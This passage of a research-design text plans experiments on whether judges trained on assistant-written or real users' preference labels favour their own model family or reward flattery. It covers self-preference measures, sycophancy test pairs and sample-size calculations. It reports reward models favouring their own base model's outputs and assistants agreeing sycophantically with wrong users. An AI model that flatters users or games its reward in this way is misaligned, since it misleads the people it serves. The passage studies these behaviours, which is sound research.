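| Assistant as evaluator and assistant as user | The role in the prompt |
| Assistant as user and trained simulator | Training on real users' data |
| Trained simulator and real users | The simulator's errors |

For the middle comparison to be fair, the simulator should start from the same assistant, as in Suh and colleagues' study. It should also learn to rate from people's ratings in other conversations. If an assistant wrote those ratings, the experiment would be circular in the same way as Naous and colleagues' work.

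Each set of labels should be used to train judges from both the base and the assistant version of another model, giving eight kinds of judge. Findings by Malik and colleagues are a reason to vary both the labels and the weights. Whatever preference data they learned from, reward models ranked the outputs of the model they started from slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data also favoured Tülu's answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

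In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a 12B base model could not apply a rubric at all, so comparing it with the assistant version mostly showed the base model's inability to judge. Training the base and assistant versions with the Bradley-Terry loss avoids the need to follow a rubric, but the researchers should still confirm that the resulting judges are about equally accurate on pairs with a clear winner.

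Real users' labels will include some careless choices because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, users have no incentive to choose carefully and may pick at random. Random choices would make users look less fond of flattery than they are. If 70% of attentive users prefer the flattering answer but one user in five chooses at random, the observed share is 66%, and the judge learns a flattery bonus of 0.66 in log-odds instead of 0.85. The paper proposes pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's and keeping the users who usually choose the stronger. In this experiment, that filter could also remove attentive users who like a different style. Showing some pairs twice would be a safer way to estimate carelessness.

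To measure family preference, the judges would compare the labelling assistant's answers with those of unrelated models. *PRIMEAPE* offers a suitable measure:

excess = (judge's rate − human rate) − average of (control judge's rate − human rate)

Each rate is the share of pairs in which the judge or the people prefer the labelling assistant's answer. If all the new judges see the same pairs, the human rate and the controls cancel out in comparisons between judges. Differences in skill remain, so the researchers would also need the replacement test used by Roytburg and colleagues, which substitutes another model's equally poor answer for the assistant's.

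A test of sycophancy would have the judges choose between a candid and an agreeable answer to a user who is wrong. The test would also need pairs in which the user is right, because otherwise a judge that had learned to mark down all agreement would get a perfect score.

The effects may be small. In the experiment with rubrics for 20 values, the average difference in inappropriate agreement was about three points. The number of independent test pairs needed for each judge to detect a difference d between two rates near p is about

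n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The two constants correspond to a 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, n is about 4,360. If both judges are run on the same pairs and disagree on a fifth of them, about 1,740 pairs are enough, because the pairs they agree on add no noise to the comparison.

More test pairs can't correct for differences between training runs. If a judge's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a three-point difference would take about seven runs with each set of labels, even with unlimited test pairs. With only one run per set, the researchers could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the labels.

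If the judges differed, the next step would be to train an assistant with each judge and test the assistants on people, both immediately and after those people had seen the results of the advice. Simulated conversations could provide a cheaper check. In *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, three assistants were sycophantic about as often when a different model played the user. The choice of simulator therefore seems to matter less for detecting sycophancy than it might for training, though *FIGS* compared only prompted simulators.
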